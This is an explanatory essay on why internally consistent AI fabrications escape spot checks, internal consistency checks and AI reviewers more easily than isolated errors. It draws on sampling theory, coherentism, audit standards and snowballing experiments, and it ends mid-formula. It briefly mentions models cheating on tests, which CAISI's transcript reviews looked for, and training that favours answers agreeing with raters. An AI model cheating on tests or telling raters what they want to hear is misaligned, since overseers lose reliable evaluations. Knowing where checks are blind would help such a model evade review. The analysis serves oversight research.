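# Why internally coherent AI fabrications are harder to oversee than isolated errors

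## What a coherent fabrication is and how AI output is checked

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements. Researchers usually call these hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent, grammatical text that is factually wrong or has no support in outside evidence. A hallucination can be a single wrong detail in an otherwise sound text, or it can come with supporting detail, such as a reference with plausible authors, a court case with quotations, or a report whose table, text and summary agree. Anyone who checks such a text only by comparing its parts will find nothing wrong. This is the main reason to think that falsehoods that fit together are harder to oversee than isolated ones. The main counterargument is that invented details are often easy to expose by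 checking outside sources.

### One report in two versions

Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether its secondary schools should start later in the morning. The council, its report and the study described below are imaginary.

The only error in the first version of the report is a date. Page 3 gives 2016 as the year a neighbouring district moved its first lesson to nine o'clock. The correct year is 2018, which appears in the attendance table on page 7.

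In the second version the dates are right, but page 3 describes a study that does not exist. It is attributed to Halvorsen and Pryce and covers 1,240 pupils, whose attendance rose from 91.2 to 94.3 percent after a later start. The figures are consistent throughout the report. The table on page 7 has a row for the study, with 610 pupils at one school and 630 at another, and the summary mentions a gain of 3.1 percentage points. The recommendation is based on that gain, and the reference list gives a journal, a volume and page numbers for the study.

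The invented study is a *fabrication*, content that a model presents as fact although nothing real corresponds to it. The word implies no intent to deceive. The wrong date is an *isolated error*, a false statement in otherwise sound text that the rest of the text does not support and may contradict, as the table does here. The study, with its table row, summary line and reference, is a *coherent fabrication*, a set of false statements that fit together so that each appears to confirm the others. The line between isolated errors and coherent fabrications is not sharp. An invented figure that appears once and connects to nothing else is both a fabrication and an isolated error. And if the first report had also counted "nine years of data" from the wrong date, that count would have begun to support the error.

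Now a council clerk has an hour to check the report, which contains perhaps sixty factual statements. The clerk does a *spot check*, picking six statements and judging the whole report by the results. An *internal check* compares a statement with other parts of the same output, or with further answers from the same model, as when the clerk asks the model again how many pupils took part. An *external check* compares it with a record that exists independently of the output, such as an index of education papers or the minutes of the neighbouring district. If the clerk picks the date, an internal check against page 7 exposes the error. An internal check on the study finds only agreement, but a search of the index for Halvorsen and Pryce finds nothing.

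Automated checkers divide in a similar way. Alansari and Luqman distinguish self-consistency methods, which look for contradictions without outside evidence, from retrieval-based methods, which compare the text with external knowledge and depend heavily on the quality of that knowledge.

External checks also differ in depth. A third version of the report might cite a real study of sleep and exam grades as evidence about attendance. The clerk would find the study in the index and would discover the problem only by reading it. This error is an *unsupported citation*, a real source cited for something it does not say.

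The clerk might also ask a second AI model to check the report. If that model learned from mostly the same text as the first, it may rate Halvorsen and Pryce as plausible for the same reasons the first model produced them. *Correlated errors* are errors that two checkers, or a checker and the system it checks, tend to make on the same items. They make a second opinion less useful.

### Three kinds of fit

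"Coherent" can refer to three different relations, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

False details can fit together within a single item, such as the fields of one reference. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002). DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods (Harvard, 2005), and Llama gave one about learning and playing games (MIT, 2007). None had the right title or year. Yet each answer joins a credible topic to a credible university and date, so a reader who saw only one would have no cue that it was wrong.

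False statements in separate places can also be consistent with each other, as with page 3 of the council's report, the two school totals on page 7 and the figure in the summary. Each number has to be plausible and also add up with the others across several pages.

Finally, a false statement can fit what the reader already believes or expects. A councillor who favours later lessons will find a gain of 3.1 points unsurprising, whether or not any evidence supports it. This kind of fit needs no supporting text, so even an isolated error can have it.

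In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in published papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. When given documents in large batches, the model reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of the papers. Each invented finding was internally consistent, with a page number, a supposed original wording and a reason. The findings also fitted what the researchers were looking for, because they had the same absurd style as the planted phrases. A text search for the reported phrases would have exposed every invented finding.

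Much of the available evidence concerns how well the details of a single item fit together. The most common examples are invented references in scientific papers, which have only a handful of fields, and invented cases in court filings. These are convenient to study because an index or a court database can show whether the item exists. They are a weaker guide to long reports whose sections support one another, where the worry about oversight is most serious.

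### How a model writes, and how people train it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the system picks one and appends it. For a text of three tokens, the probability of the whole is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". Longer texts extend the same product. As Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, explain, this makes it difficult for a model to revisit an earlier choice. Once "1,240 pupils" stands on page 3, it is part of the input for everything after it, and a table that adds up to 1,240 becomes a likelier continuation than one that does not. Most current models work this way. The alternative that Bertolani and colleagues test, diffusion, starts from a corrupted or masked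 sequence and refines many tokens in parallel over repeated passes.

The order in which a model writes may help explain why false details agree with each other, but it does not explain why they are false. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise simply from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time.

After this first stage of training on a large body of text, developers train the model further, partly on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers first show the model good answers to questions, so that it learns to answer instead of continuing the text. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and adjust the language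 model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, for example because it is clearer or less wrong. Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them and answers of certain lengths and formats. A rater who compared the council's report with and without the Halvorsen and Pryce study, and looked nothing up, could easily prefer the version with the study, and training would then favour similar answers. Developers now also use ratings from AI models and, in fields such as mathematics, rewards based on automatic tests of the answer.

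The tests that developers use to compare models also encourage guessing. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance and usually better. The guesses tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been honest.

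### Why overseers sample

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, leave a transcript of every step, and reviewers can rarely read everything. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the UK government, reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that one set of tests produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a later guide by institute staff and colleagues from several other organisations, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call reading every transcript of a large dataset "impractical". They recommend sampling, either at random or strategically. A strategic sample might favour runs with error messages, scores close to the pass mark, or successes that took suspiciously few steps. For some transcripts, they suggest reading only the beginning and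 the end. Strategic sampling works well when problems leave visible signs, but a fabrication that agrees with the text around it may leave none.

The other way to cope with volume is to delegate the checking to AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this to find out whether models had cheated on its tests. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes manual review of every transcript as infeasible. It gave the transcripts to several AI reviewers, each of which returned scores with a confidence rating, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, and combined the scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that careful human oversight of future systems will be too expensive to apply to every action, so cheaper AI judges will do most of the oversight, although they will be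 less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) established the term. It describes how a designer may know how to judge a system's work properly, but doing so may take too much time or effort to repeat often, so the system learns from "bad extrapolations from limited samples". For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants to know how satisfied a person would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. That check misses dirt under the rug, which a detailed inspection would find.

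Six years later, the emphasis had moved to difficulty. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can consist of labels, rewards or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. To study this before such systems exist, they propose experiments in which non-experts try to get dependable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts judge the outcome only at the end. For example, a group of non-clinicians might seek sound medical advice from a model without consulting doctors or the medical literature. They could ask the same question in many different ways and trust an answer only if it stays the same each time and the reasons given for it are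 sensible-sounding and consistent. Bowman and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed to work. It relies on internal checks alone, which a coherent fabrication would pass.

Reviewers can miss errors because they lack time or because the task is too hard, and the two problems need different remedies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, but treats people's poor judgment of hard tasks, even with full information and plenty of time, as a fundamental limit. An invented reference is mostly a problem of time and attention, because a clerk with access to an index can quickly check whether it exists. An invented laboratory measurement, or an invented result from an agent's own test run, may be hard to check even with plenty of time, because the only record of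 it may be the one the model wrote.

### What "harder to oversee" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and the council's report shows that they can come apart.

A falsehood may be *less likely to be detected*, meaning that a given check catches it less often. Comparing pages, for example, catches the wrong date but misses the invented study. A falsehood may also be *more likely to be believed*, even by readers who check nothing. A councillor, for instance, may trust a claim more when it comes with a sample size and a journal. Belief matters especially in training, where the model learns partly from raters' preferences.

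A falsehood may also take *more effort to check*, meaning more time or expertise to reach a confident verdict. By this measure, the invented study could well be easier to check than the wrong date. One search for its authors is enough to cast doubt on everything that depends on it, whereas the clerk might have had to visit another district's archive to check the date if the table had not shown it was wrong. Lastly, a falsehood may be *harder to repair* once found. The date can be corrected by changing one number, but removing the study means deleting a reference, a paragraph and a table row, rewriting the summary, and asking whether the recommendation still stands.

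A fair comparison also has to hold the number of false statements constant. The second version of the report contains more of them than the first, so any difference between the two could come from quantity as much as from coherence. The checker, the time available and the access to outside records must stay the same too. The question is whether, when false statements support one another instead of standing alone, the checker detects them less often, believes them more readily, needs more effort to reach a verdict, or has more to correct afterwards.

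## Theory: what spot checks and mutual agreement can show

Suppose that a share p of the statements in a text are false and that a checker picks n statements at random. Let s be the chance that a check exposes a false statement once it lands on one. A single check finds a fault with probability ps, because it has to land on a false statement and then expose it, and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the checks are independent of one another, all n find nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds a fault is therefore

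1 − (1 − ps)^n.

Plant inspectors use the same formula. In the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a guideline for inspecting shipments, p is the infestation level and s is the "efficacy of detection". Inspectors are advised not to assume 100 percent efficacy, since some pests are hard to see and some diseased plants have no symptoms. For a 95 percent chance of noticing a 5 percent infestation in a large shipment, inspectors have to examine 59 units if they recognise every infested one, 119 if they recognise half, and 598 if they recognise one in ten.

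### Five checks on forty statements

A clerk checks five of the 40 statements in a hypothetical report. The report might contain four isolated errors, or 20 false statements that support one another, as the council's report would if it relied much more on the invented study by Halvorsen and Pryce.

With external checks against a complete record, s = 1. The clerk does not check the same statement twice, so the chance of missing all 4 isolated errors is

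36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57,

and the clerk catches at least one about 43 percent of the time. (The general formula, which lets a checker pick the same statement twice, gives 41 percent.) With 20 false statements, the same calculation gives about 98 percent.

Internal checks, which compare a statement with the rest of the text, reverse the order. An isolated error often clashes with something else in the text, so suppose a check exposes it 80 percent of the time. Then ps = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and five checks catch an error about 34 percent of the time. If a check exposes a false statement that fits its neighbours only 5 percent of the time, ps = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and five checks succeed about 12 percent of the time.

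These cases differ in the number of false statements and in how well those statements fit together. The table adds a report with 20 isolated errors, so its last two rows differ only in coherence.

| False statements among forty | Five external checks | Five internal checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 isolated errors | 43% | 34% |
| 20 isolated errors | 98% | 92% |
| 20 mutually supporting statements | 98% | 12% |

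The result depends on the assumed values 0.8 and 0.05. Going from 4 false statements to 20 multiplies p by five, so the fabrication is harder to find by internal checks only if coherence cuts s by more than a factor of five, from 0.8 to below 0.16. Experiments are needed to show whether coherence has that large an effect in real text.

A clerk with enough extra time to compare all 40 statements with the rest of the report will almost certainly find one of the 4 isolated errors, but will expose the 20 mutually supporting statements only 64 percent of the time.

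Even that figure is generous, because it assumes the checks are independent. The table row, the summary line and the recommendation in the council's report all depend on one invented study. Suppose that in 5 percent of such fabrications the model has contradicted itself, so that checking any of the false statements would expose the problem, and that the other 95 percent contain no contradictions. Once the clerk has checked one false statement and found no contradiction, checking four more adds nothing. Five checks then succeed about 5 percent of the time, the same as a single check that lands on a false statement. Asking five AI models for their opinion has the same problem to the extent that the models make the same mistakes.

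A checker who finds nothing wrong still has to decide how far to trust the text. Veterinary scientists face this problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in a review of cattle disease surveillance. Investigators assume that the disease is present at some low level and calculate how often their tests would then all come back negative. They combine this with an estimate of how likely the disease was beforehand to work out the probability that a country with only negative tests is free of it.

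Suppose the council thinks the report is equally likely to contain the 20-statement fabrication or to be sound. Five external checks that find no problems would reduce the probability of a fabrication from 50 percent to about 2 percent, while five such internal checks would reduce it only to about 47 percent.

### Sampling whole documents

The simplest calculations assume that every animal is equally likely to be infected, but Meletis and colleagues note that infection usually differs between farms and between groups within a farm. Fakes can also cluster, which matters when the checker samples whole documents.

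Suppose an editor has 1,000 papers containing 200 fake references, picks ten papers at random, and looks up every reference in them. If each fake is in a different paper, 200 papers contain one, and the editor has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one. If the fakes are grouped ten to a paper, only 20 papers contain any, and the chance falls to about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10).

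On average, the editor finds two fakes whether they are spread out or bunched. When they are bunched, though, the editor finds none in most audits and ten or more in a few. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the editor would have to read 14 papers if the fakes were spread out. If they were bunched, the editor would have to read 138, according to the IPPC's tables.

According to the plant inspectors' guideline, bunching always makes an infestation harder to find, but the effect is small in most cases. It may not be small for AI output. If a few authors let a chatbot write their whole reference list and the rest don't use one, nearly all the fake references will be in a few papers. Similarly, in a set of AI agent transcripts, a handful of runs might contain all the invented results.

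One remedy is to spread the sample across papers. If each paper has thirty references, reading ten papers means looking up 300. If an editor instead drew 300 references at random from all 1,000 papers, the chance of finding a fake would be about 87 percent, no matter how the fakes were distributed among the papers. But the editor would have to open hundreds of papers and would learn very little about any one of them. Inspectors spread their samples in a similar way when they divide a shipment into parts and take units from every part.

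Inspectors also sometimes search where they expect pests, such as the wet section of a load of timber. The guideline allows this when the only purpose is to find the pest, but an inspector who searches only those places cannot estimate the infestation level of the whole shipment. Similarly, a clerk who checks only the reference list cannot estimate how many errors the whole document contains.

### When details corroborate a claim

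Spot checks look for faults. Readers also use the fit between details as positive evidence, and Bayes' rule shows when they are right to do so. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A detail supports a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false.

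Suppose the clerk gives even odds that the Halvorsen and Pryce study took place. The clerk then finds the paper in an index, a grant in a funder's records, a mention in school board minutes, a notice in a school newsletter, and a talk in an old conference programme. If these records arose independently, and each is twice as likely to exist if the study is real as if it is not, together they multiply the odds by 2^5, to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 percent.

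Now suppose the clerk has only the report, which also supplies five details: a table row, two school totals, a line in the summary and an entry in the reference list. Each would be good evidence if it came from another source. But once the model has written on page 3 that 1,240 pupils took part, it is likely to write matching details whether or not the study exists. Given page 3, each detail therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and all five together leave the odds about even. A reader who doubles the odds for each detail ends up 97 percent confident when the evidence warrants about 50 percent.

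Real cases can lie in between. For example, the first detail might have a ratio of 2, and each later one, given those before it, a ratio of only 1.1, because keeping an invented story consistent is slightly harder for a model than copying a true one. The combined ratio for five details is then 2 × 1.1^4, or about 2.9. The ratio can even fall below 1. If the figures in real studies usually don't quite match, for instance because pupils dropped out between one table and the next, a set of figures that matches perfectly is a mild sign of invention.

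### Lewis's witnesses

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much agreement can prove. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how they fit with other beliefs, not by a foundation of self-evident truths or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the main positions. Erik Olsson, who wrote the entry, is a leading critic of coherentism.

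An old objection is that many contradictory systems of belief can be equally coherent, so coherence cannot show which is true. The three chatbots' answers about Adam Kalai's dissertation are a small example, since each is coherent but at most one could be right.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for treating agreement as evidence in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence on its own. But a witness could tell very many false stories, so unless the witnesses are telling the truth, Lewis wrote, "this agreement is highly unlikely".

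Roche's (2010) *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Each witness has a 20 percent chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise names one of the ten at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names Smith with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If someone else is guilty, the probability is 0.08. Each accusation therefore multiplies the odds of Smith's guilt by 3.5. One accusation raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 28 percent, two raise it to 58, three to 83 and four to 94, even though each witness is unreliable.

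The argument fails in two cases. If three witnesses merely repeat what a fourth told them, the four accusations count as one, and the probability stays at 28 percent. If every witness is guessing, an accusation is equally likely whoever is guilty, and the probability stays at 10 percent no matter how many agree.

Laurence BonJour disputed the claim about guessing witnesses. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he agreed with Lewis that the witnesses must be independent, but held that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if independent witnesses agree enough, truth-telling is the only available explanation.

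Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved this wrong on the standard definitions: agreement between independent witnesses can amplify credibility their reports already have, but cannot create it. Let A be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ the reports of two witnesses. Independence means that once we know whether A is true, learning E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂. Lack of credibility means that P(A | E₁) = P(A), and likewise for E₂. Each report leaves the probability of A unchanged, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Independence allows us to multiply the ratios, so the combined ratio is also 1 and P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

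Huemer later changed his mind, and *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) defends coherentism against the proof. According to the encyclopedia, he replaces the definitions of both independence and credibility. Witnesses count as independent if, after the first has reported A, the second is still more likely to report A when it is true than when it is false. A report lacks credibility if it would leave the probability of A unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. Huemer shows that, on these definitions, agreement between witnesses whose reports lack credibility can raise the probability of A. Olsson replies that this rescues coherentism by giving up probability theorists' usual understanding of independence.

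This dispute makes little difference for a report by a single model. Huemer's own condition requires the second report to still depend on the truth after the first has been given, and a table row that a model writes to match page 3 does not meet that condition.

### Can coherence be a guide to truth?

Lewis's witnesses all say the same thing, but more often the parts of a story are different statements that fit together. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) start from the common-sense idea that a story's coherence gives us at least some reason to believe it. Several philosophers have tried to make this idea precise by measuring how coherent a set of statements is and asking whether more coherent sets are more likely to be true.

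Tomoji Shogenji's measure from 1999 is one of the simplest. For two statements it is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

which compares the chance that both are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other. When n sources all report the same statement A, the measure comes to 1/P(A)^(n − 1). For a statement with a prior probability of 0.1, five reports give a score of 10,000. That is reasonable for five witnesses, whose agreement is striking. But the measure looks only at the content of the reports, so it gives the same 10,000 to five pages by one author.

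Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a set of statements can even become less probable as it becomes more coherent. In Olsson's illustration, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set much more coherent, but the three statements together can never be more probable than the first two alone. Similarly, a sample size and two school totals make the Halvorsen and Pryce study more coherent, but each is another claim that could be false.

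Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this argument leaves out the evidence. Somebody has told us that Tweety is a penguin, and once we take such reports into account, the larger and more coherent set of claims can be the more probable one. Added detail can therefore make a set more credible when each detail comes with its own report, but the details in a text by one model have no such reports behind them.

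The more damaging results concern conditions that favour coherence, where sources are independent and partly reliable. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no ranking of stories by coherence alone can guarantee that a more coherent story is more credible when everything else is equal. Their proof uses pairs of three-statement stories in which the reliability of the sources determines which story is more credible.

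A hypothetical pair shows how that can happen. The table gives the probability, before any reports, that none, one, two or all three of a story's statements are false.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Story B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A separate source now reports each statement. If each source is five times as likely to report its statement when it is true as when it is false, the probability that the whole story is true rises to 67 percent for A and 60 percent for B. Sources this reliable seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single false statement, which is less likely in A. If the ratio is only 1.25, the probabilities are 14.7 percent for A and 15.2 percent for B. Poor sources are more prone to making two mistakes, and A has a high prior probability of two false statements. Whichever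 story we call more coherent, there is a level of source reliability at which the other is more likely to be true.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Against Coherence* (2005). He considered two witnesses who both report A and whose reliability is uncertain. He showed how to choose the probability that they are reliable so that greater coherence goes with a lower probability of truth, for any measure of coherence that depends in any way on the probabilities in this case. In a review of the book, Huemer (2006) summarises its conclusion that a high degree of coherence does not ensure a high probability of truth, and that more coherence does not in general make truth more likely, even when all else is equal.

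These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a weaker connection between coherence and truth is still possible. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, point out several ways to resist both results. One strategy in the debate is to hold more things fixed when comparing two stories, though Olsson warns that holding enough fixed would make coherence track truth by definition. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Roche has proved that learning that a set is coherent raises the probability of each of its members, though perhaps only slightly. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that in a standard case, some measures track the reliability of the sources, though not the truth of their reports.

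Olsson also accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. This use of coherence matters most to a clerk, who finds the wrong date by noticing a contradiction. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the text is accurate, and how weak depends on whether the parts of the text had separate origins.

### Error and fraud in auditing

Accountants have long had to look for faults in documents that someone may have written to agree with each other. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which sets standards for auditors in many countries, published *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, its standard on fraud, in 2025. The standard applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act behind a misstatement was intentional, and defines fraud as an intentional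 act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage.

According to the IAASB, an auditor is more likely to miss a serious misstatement that results from fraud than one that results from error, and procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud. Fraud is harder to detect because the people who commit it may hide it by forging documents, leaving out transactions or lying to the auditor, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. An invoice, a delivery note and a ledger entry normally confirm one another because three people wrote them separately. If the three people colluded, or one of them wrote everything, the match is no evidence that the records are true. The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can often alter the records themselves.

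The IAASB bases its claim on professional experience, and the standard gives no detection rates. Its remedies still fit the arithmetic of internal and external checks. Auditors must investigate when people in a company give inconsistent answers, which is an internal check. When they suspect a document is not authentic, the standard's suggested next steps include an external check, confirming the document directly with the third party. Signs that may raise suspicion include serial numbers out of sequence, an unusual layout and a file last edited after its supposed completion. But the standard does not require auditors to look for forgeries, so they may never contact the third party about a forged document that shows no such sign.

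The comparison with AI fails on intent, because a model need not intend anything when it invents a study. By the IAASB's definition, an unintended falsehood is an error. But fraud is hard to detect because the false records agree with each other, and a model can produce such records without any plan to deceive. A coherent fabrication can therefore look like fraud even when it is an error by that definition.

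The missing intent also leaves checkers with fewer clues about where to search. Auditors look for motives, such as pressure on managers to meet a profit target, but a model may invent a reference in a passage where nobody stands to gain. However, a dishonest manager may persuade a supplier to confirm a false invoice, whereas a chatbot that invents a court case has nobody at the court to confirm it. External checks should therefore work better against most AI fabrications than against a well-organised fraud. This advantage shrinks when an AI agent keeps the only record of its own work, much like a manager who controls the accounts.

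### More detail, more chances of refutation

An obvious objection to the idea that coherent fabrications are harder to catch is that each additional invented fact gives a checker another chance to find an error. With external checks, the chance of catching a fault does rise, from 43 percent with 4 false statements to 98 percent with 20.

The objection assumes that each detail can be checked against a record. Suppose that only the reference list entry, out of the 20 false statements, can be looked up, because attendance figures for individual schools are not public. Five random checks out of forty will include that entry 12.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the internal checks. The clerk can recover most of the loss by asking where each statement comes from. Any of the 20 then leads back to Halvorsen and Pryce, a search for them finds nothing, and the chance of success is again 98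 percent.

When a reviewer checks a model's statements only against each other, extra detail helps expose a fabrication only if the model contradicts itself. Four statements form 6 pairs that might conflict, and twenty form 190. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of conflicting, a set of twenty would contain at least one contradiction 85 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, it would contain one only 17 percent of the time, and the reviewer would have to compare all 190 pairs to be sure of finding it. Computer scientists can rewrite some mathematical proofs so that any false proof must fail in many places, which makes a few random checks enough, but ordinary prose lacks this property. A model that gets better at remembering what it has written will contradict itself less often, whether or not the studies it describes are real.

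## Experiments on models: how false detail is produced and when repeated questions expose it

A model's earlier text is part of its input, so the table on page 7 of the council's report can match the invented study on page 3 without any planning. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this in terms of learned associations. Phrases already in the text make some continuations more probable, whether those phrases are true or false. In one of its examples, a mention of *The Lion King* strengthens a model's association with the wrong answer "Elton John".

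### One false statement leads to others

A model may support a false claim with false details because it has learned nothing better, or it may do so even though it would have got those details right if asked about them separately. To distinguish these cases, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of twelve one-way flights connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and no in the other two.

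A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, such as a factor, a senator or a flight. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, though their product is 9685. It also said that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When Zhang and colleagues asked about each supporting claim by itself in a new session, GPT-4 said that 13 is not a factor of 9677 and that Hale went to Bowdoin. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false supporting claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own. The researchers call this pattern *snowballing*.

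They attribute this to word order. In English, "yes" or "no" usually comes before the explanation, and both models began that way more than 95 percent of the time. But these questions take several steps to work out, and the model has to produce its first word in a single step, so that word is often wrong. The rest of the answer then has to follow from it. After "No, it can be factored into", the natural continuation is a pair of factors, whether or not any exist.

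ChatGPT answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17 percent, but the researchers had chosen questions to bring out snowballing, so the results do not show how common it is in everyday use. The recognition rates may also be somewhat inflated. In the prime-number test every proposed factor was wrong, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the errors. The models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10 percent of the prime questions and at most 30 percent of the flight questions. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved snowballing. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when only two did, and then listed the nonexistent flight among the options. Reasoning first means the model doesn't have to guess the answer in its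 first word, but a false step in the reasoning can still affect later steps.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in ordinary long answers. The study used open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An AI checker with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The table covers four sizes of the Qwen3 model and includes only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

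| Model size (parameters) | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that bigger models snowball faster. But the difference in percentage points goes from 6 to 20 and then stays at about 21, so the ratio keeps rising mainly because the larger models make fewer errors to begin with. Starting rates also affect the comparison within a single answer. On one set of general-knowledge prompts, the share of unsupported claims made by the largest Qwen3 model rose by 153 percent between the start and end of an answer, from 11 percent to roughly 28 percent. For the smallest model, it rose by only 14 percent, from 63 percent to roughly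 72 percent.

A larger model's answers contain fewer errors, but the errors are more clustered, which makes them harder for a reviewer to find by sampling a few documents.

Errors could also come in runs because some parts of a topic are harder than others, without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by changing how the models chose their words. In one experiment, a larger model ran alongside the smaller one as it wrote. Wherever the two diverged sharply, the program made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which they differed by an unusually large amount, in either direction. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. Chakrabarti describes these reductions as an upper limit, because the larger model ran throughout and the figures come from the best setting for each model.

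A second experiment changed only the words between two consecutive false claims, and this prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims. This is closer to a direct test of whether one fabrication leads to another. However, Chakrabarti selected these cases because the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text would have made some of those claims true.

### Do fabrications read more like stories?

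If false details follow from one another, fabricated answers might read more smoothly than true ones. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that they do, and that this can be valuable because people also use stories to make sense of things. They trained a program on Reddit posts to recognise stories, then ran it on three collections of conversational replies that other researchers had already labelled as true or hallucinated. The program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled a story.

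Hallucinated replies had higher average scores in all three collections, with 0.62 against 0.52 in the first, 0.66 against 0.56 in the second, and 0.655 against 0.638 in the third. But people wrote all the original replies in the first collection and some of those in the second. The third was the only collection in which a modern chatbot, ChatGPT, wrote all the hallucinated replies, and it had the smallest difference.

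Sui and colleagues also report that story-like replies were more coherent, as measured by another program. The association is statistically significant because the sample has more than 65,000 observations, but it is very weak. With a pseudo-R² of 0.004, knowing how story-like a reply is hardly helps to predict how coherent it is. So the study gives little reason to expect that a reader could spot a fabrication by its smoothness, or that fabrications are generally much smoother than true answers.

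### Asking again in a fresh session

Snowballing suggests a way to check a model's output without any outside source. The figure "1,240" may appear on page 7 only because it appears on page 3. To test this, the clerk can open a new session, without page 3 in the context, and ask how many pupils took part in the Halvorsen and Pryce study.

Suppose that the model's possible answers to this question have probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Two separate answers then agree with probability

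q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

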